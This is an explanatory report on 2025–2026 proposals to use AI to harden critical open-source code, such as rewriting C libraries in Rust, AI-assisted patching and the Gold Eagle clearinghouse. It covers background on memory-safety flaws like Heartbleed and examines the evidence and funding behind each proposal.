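# Proposals to harden critical open-source code in bulk with AI before attackers' AI matures

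## Why harden critical code in bulk, and why now?

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, copy and change. Much of it reaches users inside other products as libraries, which are packages of code that do a common job, such as encrypting a connection or unpacking an image. A flaw in a popular library is therefore present in every product that includes it. *Operation Patchlight* (2025), a proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, cites an assessment that 70% of the code in commercial use derives from open-source libraries, and names hospitals, power grids and banks among the places that run it.

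Hardening software means making it more difficult to exploit. Programmers can repair its flaws, rewrite it in a safer language or prove mathematically that it behaves as intended. All of this takes skilled people. In *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry call labour the main bottleneck and expect AI to ease it. Their essay is one of several proposals for governments to pay for using AI to harden many critical codebases at once. It focuses on memory-safety flaws, which make up a large share of the serious bugs in operating systems, browsers and network software.

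### How a memory-safety flaw becomes an exploit

A running program keeps its data in memory, where a web page, a visitor's password and an encryption key may lie close together. A memory-safety flaw is a bug that lets a program read or write memory it should not. An attacker may use such a bug to read secrets, or to overwrite data that controls the program and, in the worst case, make it run the attacker's own code.

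Heartbleed, the best-known example of a stray read, was a bug in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts connections for web servers and many other programs. The OpenSSL project disclosed it on 7 April 2014. The bug was in the heartbeat, a minor feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected by sending it a short message, which the other computer sends back. Each heartbeat message includes a number that states its length. Cloudflare's *Answering the Critical Question* (2014) explains line by line how OpenSSL's code read that number, set aside a reply buffer of that size, copied that many bytes starting from the beginning of the message, and sent the result. The code never compared the stated length with the real one. An attacker could send almost nothing, claim to have sent 65,535 bytes, and receive about 64 kilobytes of whatever lay next in the server's memory, as many times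 as they liked. The fix was a single check that discards any heartbeat whose stated length exceeds its actual length.

The memory exposed by the Heartbleed bug often held valuable data. Programs usually mark memory as free without erasing it, so passwords and login cookies from earlier visitors could still be there. Cloudflare, which runs servers for other websites, at first thought that a site's private key, the secret that proves the site's identity, was probably out of reach, because its servers loaded the key at a low address and the bug exposed only higher ones. The company put up a vulnerable server and invited the public to try to steal the key. About nine hours later two people had it, one after 2.5 million requests and the other after around 100,000. Engineers who knew their own system well had misjudged what an attacker could do with a known bug, which is a reason to fix such bugs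 without waiting for proof that someone can exploit them.

In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the web's million most popular were vulnerable when the bug was disclosed, including at least 44 of the top 100. The faulty code had been public since early 2012. In traffic recorded at four sites, they found no attacks before the disclosure and attempts from almost 700 sources after it, the first within 24 hours.

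### Why C and C++ permit these flaws

OpenSSL is written mainly in C. Programs in C and its descendant C++ handle memory through pointers, which are memory addresses. A plain pointer doesn't record how much memory it points to or whether that memory is still in use, so programmers have to keep track of both everywhere in the code, for as long as it exists.

Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) sorts memory errors by what the programmer lost track of. Heartbleed was a bounds error, in which the program reads or writes past the end of a block of memory. Bounds errors can occur even when the code includes a check. In one bug in Microsoft's Edge browser, the code correctly checked a position in a string, called a function that could change the string's length, and then copied data using the old position. A use-after-free error occurs when a program releases a block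 of memory but keeps the pointer and uses it later, when the block may hold something else. A data race occurs when two parts of a program access the same memory at the same time, at least one of them writes to it, and no lock makes them take turns.

Most modern languages, including Java, Python and C#, avoid the first two kinds of mistake with run-time checks and a garbage collector, which runs alongside the program and frees memory once nothing refers to it. The collector uses time and memory, so developers of operating-system kernels, network code and firmware have stayed with C and C++.

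Rust offers most of the same protection without a garbage collector. Its compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, requires every piece of data to have a single owner and frees the memory when that owner goes out of use. At any moment, either several parts of the program may read a piece of data or one part may change it, and the compiler rejects code that breaks these rules. Where it cannot determine in advance whether an access is within bounds, it inserts a check that runs with the program. In ordinary Rust, Heartbleed's copy would have halted with an error instead of returning neighbouring memory.

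Some tasks, such as controlling hardware directly or calling a library that remains in C, do not fit Rust's memory rules. For these, Rust has unsafe blocks, which are marked sections of code where the compiler relaxes some of its memory checks and relies on the programmer instead. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that they make up about 4% of the Rust code in Google's Android operating system. He adds that most of Rust's checks still apply inside these blocks and that reviewers examine them more closely.

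### Where the 70% comes from

Nearly every proposal for mass rewriting rests on the claim that about 70% of vulnerabilities are memory-safety flaws. The figure comes from Microsoft (2019), whose security response centre has triaged every flaw reported to the company since 2004. Memory errors in C and C++ code caused around 70% of the flaws to which Microsoft assigned a CVE number (an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) each year. Chromium's *Memory safety* found the same share among 912 bugs of high or critical severity in Google's Chrome browser since 2015. Half of Chrome's memory errors were use-after-free bugs.

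Bradley and Sastry take their figure from a collection of such counts by the security engineer Alex Gaynor. Gaynor, in *What science can tell us about C and C++'s security*, lists 66.3% for Apple's iOS 12 (173 of 261 flaws), 71.5% for one release of macOS, 65% for six months of Ubuntu's Linux kernel updates and 73.9% for the part of Firefox that handles page styling. For a codebase with millions of lines in a memory-unsafe language, he expects at least 65% of the vulnerabilities to come from memory errors. Firms with different histories and working methods found similar shares, which makes this a strong finding for software of that size. Bradley and Sastry apply it to C and C++ code in general, but their targets are small libraries with few maintainers. Gaynor's list contains no projects of that kind, so the share there may be similar, but his evidence does not establish it.

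Memory flaws' share of Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024), which attributes the drop to the language its developers use for new code. Vander Stoep reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025. The number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 (The Hacker News, 2025) to a projected 36 in 2024.

All these counts cover flaws that somebody found and fixed, which are a different set from the flaws that criminals use. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities with evidence of real attacks. *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026), from MITRE, the non-profit that classifies software weaknesses, analysed 182 entries in it from June 2024 to June 2025. The most common cause was command injection, in which a program passes an attacker's text to the operating system as a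 command. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026) attributes 20 entries to it, against 14 for use-after-free, 12 for out-of-bounds writes and 6 for heap overflows (writes past the end of a block in the program's main pool of memory). The three memory categories total 32 entries, or about 18%. This is a rough minimum, because it omits memory errors outside the top ten, some entries are too vague to classify, and some kinds of attack are hard to detect. It does not contradict Microsoft's figure, because the catalogue covers software in every language. But readers who take "70% of vulnerabilities" to mean 70% of attacks will expect too much from a change of language. An article from ACCU, a programmers' association, calls the often-quoted 70% misleading and also points to MITRE's rankings.

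The figure leaves out flaws like the one in Log4j, a Java library that programs use to record events in a log. A handful of volunteers maintained it. In 2021 researchers disclosed that it treated certain text inside a log entry as an instruction to fetch code from another computer and run it. Anyone who could get a program to log a chosen phrase, for instance by typing it into a search box, could take over the machine. Bradley and Sastry write that Chinese and Iranian attackers and ransomware gangs used the flaw, and that US state government networks were among the victims. Java is a memory-safe language and the flaw involved no stray read or write, so a faithful translation into Rust would have kept it. Bradley and Sastry concede in a footnote that Log4j was not a memory-safety exploit, and cite it because of how it was maintained.

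Much critical open-source code is exposed to memory errors. CISA and partner agencies examined 172 projects from a list of critical ones and found code in memory-unsafe languages in 52% of them. Those languages accounted for 55% of all lines, or about 174 million of 315 million, including test code. The median project had only 25 such lines, while large projects such as the Linux kernel had millions. Projects in memory-safe languages still inherit the risk through their dependencies. The automation tool Ansible, written in Python, had no memory-unsafe code of its own, but the eight packages it depends on brought in about 19,000 lines.

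### Why nobody pays for the upkeep

Bradley and Sastry count five core developers on OpenSSL when Heartbleed came to light, and cite an estimate that the clean-up cost at least $500 million. Dnsmasq, a small network program in most Linux distributions and many home routers, had one main maintainer when researchers found serious memory flaws in it in 2017.

IFP calls this a classic market failure. An attacker who finds a flaw in shared code keeps the proceeds, which can reach millions of dollars from one ransomware attack. Someone who repairs the flaw gets only a small part of the benefit, because the repair protects every other user too, and each user can hope that another will do it. The work falls to whoever maintains the code, often an unpaid volunteer. Bradley and Sastry describe the same problem as one of coordination, since companies have good reason to secure their own code but much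 less reason to secure the code they share with everyone.

The Heartbleed timeline partly fits this account. A Google employee found the bug on 21 March 2014, and Google patched its own servers that day but did not tell the OpenSSL team until 1 April. Privately funded work did lead to a public repair, but Google was protected first. IFP also notes that Alpha-Omega, an industry-backed programme for securing open-source projects, has had funding only in the low millions of dollars. Both essays argue for public spending, but they offer only a handful of cases and no measurement of how much security work goes undone. The incentive argument is sound economics, but it does not by itself show how large the gap is or that a government programme would fill it well.

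### Three ways to harden code

Finding and fixing removes a program's flaws one by one without otherwise changing it. People read the code, run analysis tools over it, or use fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs to make it fail. A fuzzer needs a harness, a small program that feeds the inputs to one part of the code, and it can only detect visible failures. A bug like Heartbleed often causes no crash, so testers add a checker that stops the program as soon as it reads memory it shouldn't. AI models can now do parts of all this work, including writing the repair. The method works on any kind of flaw, including Log4j's, and users only have to update to the new version. But it leaves every flaw that nobody found and doesn't stop programmers from adding more. Microsoft used code review, training, static analysis and large-scale fuzzing, and memory errors still made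 up about the same share of its vulnerabilities for over a decade. This doesn't prove that the tools failed, since the share would also stay steady if they reduced all kinds of flaw equally.

Rewriting code in a memory-safe language removes nearly all memory-safety vulnerabilities, including undiscovered ones. Vander Stoep reports one potential memory-safety vulnerability in roughly 5 million lines of Android's Rust, against a historical density of about 1,000 per million lines in its C and C++. Google caught the Rust vulnerability, an overflow in unsafe code, before release. The comparison somewhat overstates Rust's advantage, because most of Google's own Rust in Android dates from 2023 or later and researchers have had less time to search it, but the gap of more than a thousandfold is large enough to allow for that. A rewrite doesn't remove logic errors, injection flaws, mistakes inside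 unsafe blocks or flaws in any C libraries that the new code still calls. It can also introduce new bugs wherever the new program behaves differently from the old one.

Formal verification, or proving, goes furthest. Engineers write a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the code must do, and a computer checks a proof that the code meets it. The proof covers all possible inputs, whereas fuzzing only samples them. Engineers could not have completed a proof that OpenSSL never read outside a message's bounds while the Heartbleed bug was there. A proof does not catch anything the specification omits or gets wrong. It also relies on a trusted base, which is everything it assumes to be correct, such as the compiler and the hardware. Log4j's developers added the lookup feature on purpose, so a proof that the library matched its design would have succeeded despite the vulnerability.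 Bradley and Sastry regard Rust as a useful halfway stage because its compiler already enforces memory safety, which leaves less to prove.

### The argument for going first

Neither these methods nor the underfunding is new to 2026, but proponents say that looking for flaws has become cheaper. Attackers and defenders can use the same AI models on the same public code, so the models alone favour neither side. IFP argues that defenders can gain an advantage by searching first. If a defender finds a flaw first and repairs it in the shared source, every user who updates is rid of it, and an attacker who later runs the same search won't find it there. If an attacker finds it first, they can use it against all of those users. Bradley and Sastry argue that the balance could shift considerably towards defence if removing vulnerabilities before a system goes into use came to cost almost nothing. CISA's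 review of vulnerabilities in fiscal years 2024 and 2025 urges software producers to remove whole classes of weakness before AI-enabled discovery becomes commonplace, according to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026).

The argument is strongest for rewriting and proof, which also remove flaws that neither side has found. Finding and fixing flaws first helps only to the extent that defenders find the ones attackers would have found. Separate searchers do sometimes find the same flaw. The Finnish security firm Codenomicon discovered Heartbleed independently on 2 April 2014, twelve days after Google did. But a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw is, which endangers anyone who has not yet updated. The Heartbleed attacks that Durumeric and colleagues recorded all came after the announcement, and 3% of the encrypted sites among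 the top million were still vulnerable almost two months later.

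## What are governments being asked to fund?

On 11 August 2025, IFP published two proposals for the US government to pay for hardening open-source code. *The Great Refactor*, by Bradley and Sastry, proposes rewriting the code in Rust, while *Operation Patchlight*, by Miles Brundage, proposes repairing it in its existing language. In 2026, as AI models found more and more flaws, research institutes and members of Congress added smaller proposals, and the White House set up a scheme to coordinate repairs. Nobody has announced a budget on the scale either essay asks for. The money governments have committed to rewriting pays for research into code translation methods.

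### A non-profit to rewrite 100 million lines

Bradley and Sastry want to secure 100 million lines of code, mainly C and C++, before 2030. That equals more than half the memory-unsafe code CISA and its partners counted in 172 critical projects. Until recently a programme of this size was uneconomic, because converting one moderately sized C codebase took Rust experts several person-years, and such experts are scarce and expensive. Bradley and Sastry argue that AI can now write Rust of a quality that used to require years of experience, so the main limit is now human review, not translation.

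The work would fall to a focused research organisation (FRO), a non-profit set up for a limited time to reach one defined technical goal. It would have a few dozen staff, about $100 million and three to five years. Bradley and Sastry point to the success of FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientists, and the Lean FRO, which develops a language for writing machine-checked proofs. Both mostly build their own tools, whereas this one would have to persuade other people to replace code that already works for them. Their success is therefore better evidence that an FRO can hire good engineers than that it can change the software other people use.

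The organisation would first choose libraries that many products depend on and few people maintain. Its engineers would use AI to study each library, design a Rust version and write it. They would also build a system that automatically compares the new library's behaviour with the old one's and goes beyond ordinary tests and fuzzing. Security and Rust specialists would do the final review. Bradley and Sastry want the new code to be well documented and easy to maintain, partly because that would make it a better starting point for formal verification.

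The Rust libraries will improve security only if people install them. The organisation would therefore involve the existing maintainers early and give them migration tools and documentation. It would also lobby the people who run Linux distributions (operating systems that combine Linux with thousands of other packages) to include the new libraries.

Bradley and Sastry expect the programme to need little basic research. They advise against building elaborate tools to help today's models with translation, because later models will probably do more of it unaided. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, already funds research into new translation methods through its TRACTOR programme, and the new organisation would apply the best methods available at the time.

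### What the US government would have to do

Most of the money would be public. Bradley and Sastry suggest that DARPA, the National Science Foundation or a new interagency programme provide $50–75 million over five years, released as the organisation reaches milestones such as hardening code that federal software depends on. Companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon would supply another 30–40% of the total, along with technical help. In the essay's summary, the government would instead pay the full $100 million. A budget based on the smaller figure would work only if the companies agreed to contribute.

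In return, the companies would get early access to the finished libraries. That fits poorly with the case for public funding, because a company with early access would be protected before a hospital that runs the same library, as Google was with Heartbleed.

A technical advisory board with members from industry, CISA, the Defense Department and the National Security Agency would steer the work towards national security priorities. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, would help rewrite purchasing guidelines in favour of memory-safe software. This change could go ahead without the rest of the plan. It needs no new organisation and would also reward other people who have already written Rust libraries.

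Bradley and Sastry considered running the programme as another DARPA project, as a new team inside government, or as a federally funded research centre within a non-profit. They prefer an FRO because its independence would make it easier to attract talented staff, private donors could contribute, and managers could change direction as AI improved. The last reason is the most persuasive, because a detailed technical plan from August 2025 would already be out of date. The FRO would be only partly independent, though, because federal agencies would have seats on its board and federal money would be tied to milestones.

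Choosing an FRO also creates a problem that the essay doesn't solve, because an FRO closes after a fixed term and the libraries need upkeep for decades. Bradley and Sastry say success should be measured by the long-term sustainability of the translated libraries, including adoption rates, effects on security and the health of the surrounding projects. They set aside about a tenth of the budget for grants to maintainers, but those payments would stop with the programme unless somebody else took them over.

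### The limits its authors concede

Bradley and Sastry expect attackers to respond to safer memory handling by using other methods, especially social engineering (tricking people into giving access). They treat defence against those methods as outside the project.

Bradley and Sastry also accept that even a large set of automated tests may not establish that a Rust translation behaves like the original. Their answer relies on the discriminator-generator gap, a difference that researchers have observed between how well a model produces an output and how well it judges one. If models judge better than they write, they could check code that they could not have written reliably, but they could still miss serious errors. Bradley and Sastry add expert review and step-by-step validation, which are the stronger safeguards but use up the scarce human time that they identify as the bottleneck.

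Lack of Rust expertise is another obstacle. A maintainer who has spent twenty years with a C library may be unable or unwilling to look after its Rust replacement. Bradley and Sastry propose contacting maintainers early and supporting them with migration and AI tools. They expect resistance to fade as Rust spreads.

The most serious limit is that operators of critical infrastructure often keep outdated software because they fear that a new version will be incompatible or will disrupt a stable system. A hospital that never installs the Rust version, for example, keeps every flaw of the C version. Bradley and Sastry say that their proposal does not solve this problem.

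### Operation Patchlight would repair code and help people install the repairs

Slow installation of updates is half of the problem that *Operation Patchlight* addresses. IFP asks government, philanthropy and industry for $2.4 billion over three years, with $1.4 billion for a pillar called "Fix" and $1 billion for one called "Empower".

Under Fix, the government would persuade AI companies to give the maintainers of important open-source projects early and cheap access to each new generation of models. Companies might donate paid accounts or credit for automated use, or run unreleased models on codebases the government recommends. In exchange, officials could offer favours such as faster approval of data centre sites.

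IFP recognises that many maintainers have no time to use free AI, so it proposes that the government and philanthropists also fund non-profits to do the work. The non-profits' staff would decide which projects matter most and pay for intensive AI searches of the code. They would then generate patches with AI, check the flaws and patches by hand, and contact the maintainers. IFP would model these non-profits on Alpha-Omega, which already has a system for sorting reports by urgency.

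Empower is for the people who run computers in hospitals, power plants and similar places, often alone or in small teams. IFP reports that hospitals take 491 days on average to apply critical security updates to their equipment. Administrators have good reason to hesitate, since an update can conflict with other software the hospital needs. The government would make $1 billion in quick grants to companies and non-profits that build AI assistants for this work. An assistant would communicate by email and chat, suggest the changes needed to accommodate a new patch, and write the documentation. AI companies would separately donate at least $1 billion of AI use a year for five years, valued at their normal prices, which are higher than their costs. CISA would run or supervise a light approval process for the products that receive it. Developers could qualify for the donated AI without a grant,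 so that early grant winners would not capture the market.

Repairing code and getting the patches installed depend on each other. Attackers learn from published fixes, so a large increase in repairs could make hospitals that update slowly less safe for a time. IFP acknowledges that using AI to find vulnerabilities could simply lengthen the backlog unless defenders get help installing patches. Of the two essays, *Operation Patchlight* has the better answer to this problem.

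An assistant that can read an administrator's messages and propose changes to a hospital network would be valuable to anyone who took control of it, and IFP does not discuss that risk. Representative Matt Van Epps, who sponsored a 2026 bill on AI agents in federal systems, calls every such agent "a new potential target for adversaries", according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Administrators also usually cannot rewrite the software inside a medical device, because the manufacturer has to supply the update.

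IFP is also inconsistent about scale. It says that funders could make both pillars larger or smaller and keep the same structure, then warns that half-measures would have little effect and that the main danger is too little ambition. A legislature can start with a pilot if the smaller version is worth doing; otherwise, the case depends on a sum that no government has shown any sign of spending. IFP sets no numerical target for judging a smaller version, such as a number of repaired flaws or a shorter delay before hospitals update. Its goal is "cyberdefense dominance", by which it means raising the cost of attacks until less capable attackers give up. It hopes that Patchlight and the Great Refactor together could eventually keep out the most capable attackers too.

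### Coordination without a new budget

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that overlaps with part of Patchlight. It created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws that AI discovers. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the Treasury runs it with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, and open-source providers take part. Gold Eagle's role is to keep participants from duplicating one another's scans, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which patches to distribute first, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Participation is voluntary.

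Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse* adds that federal agencies must widen access to AI security tools for state and local governments and infrastructure operators. The order also encourages AI developers to let the government use their models early. The government may have a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Patchlight's early access, by contrast, was for maintainers, who can repair the code themselves.

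The larger difference is money. When it launched Gold Eagle in July, the White House (2026) said that the clearinghouse would use the "existing authorities and resources of the federal government". Sorting reports centrally spares a maintainer from getting ten reports when ten teams find the same flaw, but it doesn't pay the maintainer to read reports.

Industry has set up counterparts. The Linux Foundation runs Akrites with support from Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and the security company Chainguard started Athena with partners that include Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase. Cybersecurity Dive reports that both involve participants in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, through which the two companies work with selected organisations on defence. The government has not named Gold Eagle's corporate members, though Anthropic has said it would join. Patchlight's idea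 of bringing AI companies, security firms and open-source projects together has therefore partly happened, but without the grants that were supposed to go with it.

### RAND's four-to-six-week cycles

By the summer of 2026, the programmes run by AI companies had results that other defenders could learn from. *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement*, published by the US policy institute RAND on 27 August 2026, proposes a series of technical meetings to collect and share those lessons. In each cycle of four to six weeks, practitioners from different sectors would examine what AI code analysis can currently do, review the findings of Glasswing, Daybreak and similar programmes, and write concrete guidance for infrastructure operators who want to start checking their own software with AI. The paper, sponsored by the Hewlett Foundation, draws on discussions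 with more than two dozen experts in academia, industry and government.

The plan's best feature is its short cycle. A group that meets every few weeks can correct its guidance, while guidance that took a year to write would describe models that attackers had already replaced. The plan would also cost far less than a rewriting programme and wouldn't require agreement on one method beforehand. But it produces advice, which operators need skilled staff and money to follow, and the places IFP worries about have little of either. The RAND researchers describe a way for operators to begin, but other people would still have to repair the code.

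The Institute for Security and Technology announced a similar effort on the same day. Its Fragile Foundations Sprint brings people together to prepare practical guidance on protecting essential services from AI-powered attacks (IST, 2026). The sprint starts from the services that must keep running, while RAND starts from the software and the tools for analysing it. The two efforts overlap enough that the groups would do well to share participants and findings.

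Other proposals from that summer are mainly requests for access and coordination. In August, more than 100 technology, security and financial firms signed an open letter calling on governments, AI laboratories and security vendors to give infrastructure operators more access to defensive models and threat intelligence, according to IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026). In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies urges the executive branch to work with companies to identify, rank and patch vulnerabilities, and says that users of business software should harden their defences within months. That deadline is much earlier than 2030 and suits patching far better than rewriting.

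### Bills before the US Congress

On 21 September 2026, after a series of cyberattacks on water facilities, Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act, the proposal closest to Patchlight's Empower pillar. It would authorise $100 million for a CISA pilot from 2027 to 2031. Starks (2026) reports in *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* that CISA would buy AI services and provide them free to infrastructure operators, with technical help, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their systems. Non-profit, publicly owned, rural and small operators would have priority. Gottheimer argues that local communities cannot afford the AI use that such searches require.

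An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would have to provide the money in a separate law. Starks notes that the administration has cut CISA's funding significantly, although MeriTalk reports that Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for the agency for fiscal year 2027. The $1 billion that IFP wanted to spend on open-source repairs in 2027 alone would be more than a third of that. By comparison, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, has announced a water-security pilot in Texas that has no significant budget and relies on companies volunteering their services.

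Gottheimer's bill would fund operators to protect their own systems. If a hundred water companies use the same faulty library, each could spend part of its AI allowance finding the same flaw, and someone would still have to get the fix into the shared source. Paying for one thorough search of the library would be cheaper. But operators also need to find wrong settings and old versions on their own networks, which can't be found by reading open-source code.

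Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced a second bill called the AI Cyber Defense Act on 22 October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry on voluntary standards for defensive AI and for protecting AI models from foreign copying, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. In November, House Republicans introduced four bills that would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, help agencies control their AI agents, write an existing role of the Department of Homeland Security into law, and recruit AI experts to CISA. As ExecutiveGov describes them, none would pay anyone to repair or rewrite code.

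### Public money already committed to rewriting

Canonical, which publishes the Linux distribution Ubuntu, is funding a three-year doctoral project at the University of Bristol on translating C into Rust automatically. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, is matching Canonical's support. One of the project's supervisors at Canonical explains the plan in *Investing in automated C to Rust translation* (2026). The aim is a system that can turn repositories of several hundred thousand lines into safe, correct Rust that is pleasant enough for people to maintain.

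The researchers plan to divide each repository into pieces while tracking how the pieces depend on one another. A language model trained on known translations will write the Rust code. Fuzzing and more formal comparisons will check it against the original C, and a repair tool will trace any failure to the likely mistake and try to correct it. The team will treat the model's output as untrusted until they have evidence that it preserves the original behaviour. The project's leaders, Wang and David, have already built a translator that works out which pointer owns each piece of memory, because simpler tools tend to copy C's unsafe use of pointers into unsafe Rust.

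The researchers will test the system on two programs central to Ubuntu's security. AppArmor restricts which files and system functions each program may use, and snap-confine sets up the isolated environment for applications packaged in Ubuntu's own format. Canonical has not promised to replace either program with the result. Work begins late in 2026, so the project should end around 2029.

Canonical disagrees with Bradley and Sastry about how much research remains. Its list of unsolved problems includes how to split a large codebase and how to prove two programs equivalent when the C contains undefined behaviour (operations whose result the C standard does not fix). Such code may have no single correct behaviour to reproduce. Canonical wrote a year later than Bradley and Sastry and ships this software, so its caution deserves weight. But it was also announcing a research project, and ordinary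 improvements in AI models could solve some of these problems before the project's student finishes, as Bradley and Sastry predicted.

Governments also fund useful related projects, though none of these rewrites critical libraries in bulk. DARPA is backing a team that combines AI with formal methods to produce Rust code that engineers can verify, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025). UKRI has put £21 million into CHERI, a processor design in which the hardware checks the bounds of each pointer. CHERIoT (2025), a project that adapts the design for small devices, reports that part of the money will bring its Rust support to production quality. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency commissioned $745,000 of work on the FreeBSD operating system to improve its security tools, make its build process more secure and reduce technical debt, according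 to FreeBSD's *Infrastructure Modernization*.

### Who has funded The Great Refactor?

No government, company or foundation had publicly announced funding for the Great Refactor by the autumn of 2026. In June its web page still carried the line that projects in the series "need people to build them". That line is weak evidence by itself, because other essays in the series carry it, as *Operation Patchlight* still did in August.

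Private money is available in principle. In January, IFP (2026) invited new pitches for the series, counted more than $25 billion flowing into AI resilience and AI for science from donors such as the OpenAI Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, and offered to connect authors with funders. If a large donor took up the Great Refactor, the case for federal money would shrink to what only government can do, such as changing its own purchasing rules. Time is a tighter constraint than money. An organisation that opened in January 2027 would have three years until the deadline, the shortest time Bradley and Sastry allow for the work.

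The table sets the proposals beside the schemes that already have support.

| Proposal or scheme | Method | Funder | Organisation | Deadline | Stated measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Great Refactor | Rewrite libraries in Rust with AI | US government and companies asked; none announced | Focused research organisation | Before 2030 | 100 million lines secured; adoption, security impact and project health, without thresholds |
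| Operation Patchlight | Repair flaws with AI; give operators AI tools | Government, philanthropy and industry asked; none announced | Federal coordination, with grants to non-profits and companies | 2025–2027; donated AI use for five years | Costlier attacks, without a numerical target |
| RAND convenings | Review AI code analysis and write guidance | None named in the summary | Recurring meetings of practitioners | Four to six weeks per cycle | Concrete guidance for operators |
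| Gottheimer's AI Cyber Defense Act | Give operators AI services and technical help | Congress asked to authorise $100 million | CISA pilot | 2027–2031 | Operators able to find and repair vulnerabilities |
| Gold Eagle | Coordinate scanning and patches | Existing federal resources | Clearinghouse in the Treasury | Already running | Faster patching on a larger scale |
| Canonical and Bristol project | Research on translating C into Rust | Canonical and UKRI, committed | Doctoral project | About 2029 | Large repositories translated into safe, correct and maintainable Rust |

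## Which code should come first, and is old code worth rewriting?

Bradley and Sastry set a target of 100 million lines but name no libraries for the new organisation to start with. Its staff would rank libraries by popularity, state of maintenance, importance to security and difficulty of translation. An ideal candidate would be widely used and short of staff or money, with enough tests to show whether a translation works correctly. Bradley and Sastry suggest starting with parsers, network protocols and system utilities, where some of the most severe flaws have occurred.

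A parser is code that reads data in some format, such as an image or a web page, and works out its structure. Parsers and protocol code handle data from strangers, who can falsify the lengths and positions in it, as attackers did with Heartbleed. System utilities often run with high privileges, so an attacker who takes over one may control the whole machine.

Chromium's developers apply a similar test, the Rule of Two, which Larsen (2025) recommends as a guide in *Translating C to Rust*. Under this rule, code should never combine untrusted input, a memory-unsafe language and the lack of a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits the damage a hijacked program can do). Developers can satisfy the rule by rewriting the code in Rust or by putting the old code in a sandbox. Bradley and Sastry's criteria don't cover whether a library is already sandboxed, so a list based on them could make some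 rewrites look more urgent than they are.

### Are the four examples memory-safety flaws?

Bradley and Sastry illustrate the danger with flaws in the open-source projects OpenSSL, dnsmasq, BlueZ and Exim. They describe two of the four flaws incorrectly, and one of those two was not a memory-safety flaw.

The OpenSSL entry is Heartbleed, a clear case of an out-of-bounds read. The dnsmasq entry is also sound. Dnsmasq looks up internet names and assigns network addresses for devices on a local network. In 2017 researchers found that an attacker could make it write past the end of a block of memory while it prepared a reply. Rust's checks would have stopped both errors.

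Bradley and Sastry list CVE-2017-1000251, a flaw in Linux's Bluetooth software, BlueZ, which they describe as a heap overflow that allowed complete takeover of a device by radio. NVD's *CVE-2017-1000251*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, instead describes a stack overflow. The stack is the part of memory holding the working data of functions in progress, including the address each one returns to. Compilers can protect that address by placing a secret value next to it and adding code that halts the program if the value changes. Red Hat's *CVE-2017-1000251* says the company's Linux systems had this protection on most types of processor, where an attacker could crash them but probably not take them over.

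The BlueZ flaw was still a memory error that ordinary Rust would have prevented. But the faulty code was in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A small team can offer users a replacement for an old library, but replacing part of the kernel requires the agreement of the kernel's developers.

By one scan, 57% of public email servers ran Exim in 2019. An Exim flaw found that year, CVE-2019-10149, involved no memory corruption, according to *The Return of the WIZard* (2019), the advisory from Qualys, the security firm that discovered it. Bradley and Sastry list it as a heap overflow in the code that expands strings. Exim has a small template language that can run commands, and its delivery code passed the recipient's address to the function that interprets this language. An attacker with an account on the machine could send mail to an address that contained a command, and Exim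 would run the command with full administrator rights. Attacking a server with default settings from outside was slower, because the method Qualys found required keeping a connection open for seven days by sending a byte every few minutes.

This was command injection, and a faithful Rust translation would have reproduced it. Bradley and Sastry add "and later" to the entry, so they may also have had other Exim flaws in mind, but the one they name does not support their case. Counting Log4j, Rust would have prevented the flaws in three of the essay's five cases. The essay also cites the Slammer and WannaCry attacks, which exploited memory errors, but in Microsoft products whose code an open-source programme could not rewrite.

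Five cases are weak evidence of the general share of memory flaws, and the counts from Microsoft and Google are much better evidence. The errors matter more for choosing which code to rewrite, because a library can have a bad security record for reasons that a new language would not change. The organisation's staff should therefore check the cause of each past flaw before counting it in favour of a rewrite.

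### How DARPA and Alpha-Omega chose

DARPA had to choose open-source projects for its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition from 2023 to 2025 between cyber reasoning systems, programs that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. According to Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) in *SoK*, the organisers began with a list of projects important to critical infrastructure and healthcare. They then worked with the team behind OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service that continuously fuzzes open-source code, to add the projects it did not yet support. OSS-Fuzz supplied the build tools and test harnesses for each project, whereas in the semifinal the organisers had spent a lot of engineering time preparing each project by hand.

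The scored challenges in the final came from 24 projects, ten of them in Java, including Log4j. The Great Refactor would have no reason to translate the Java projects, but DARPA could include them because its competitors repaired code in its original language.

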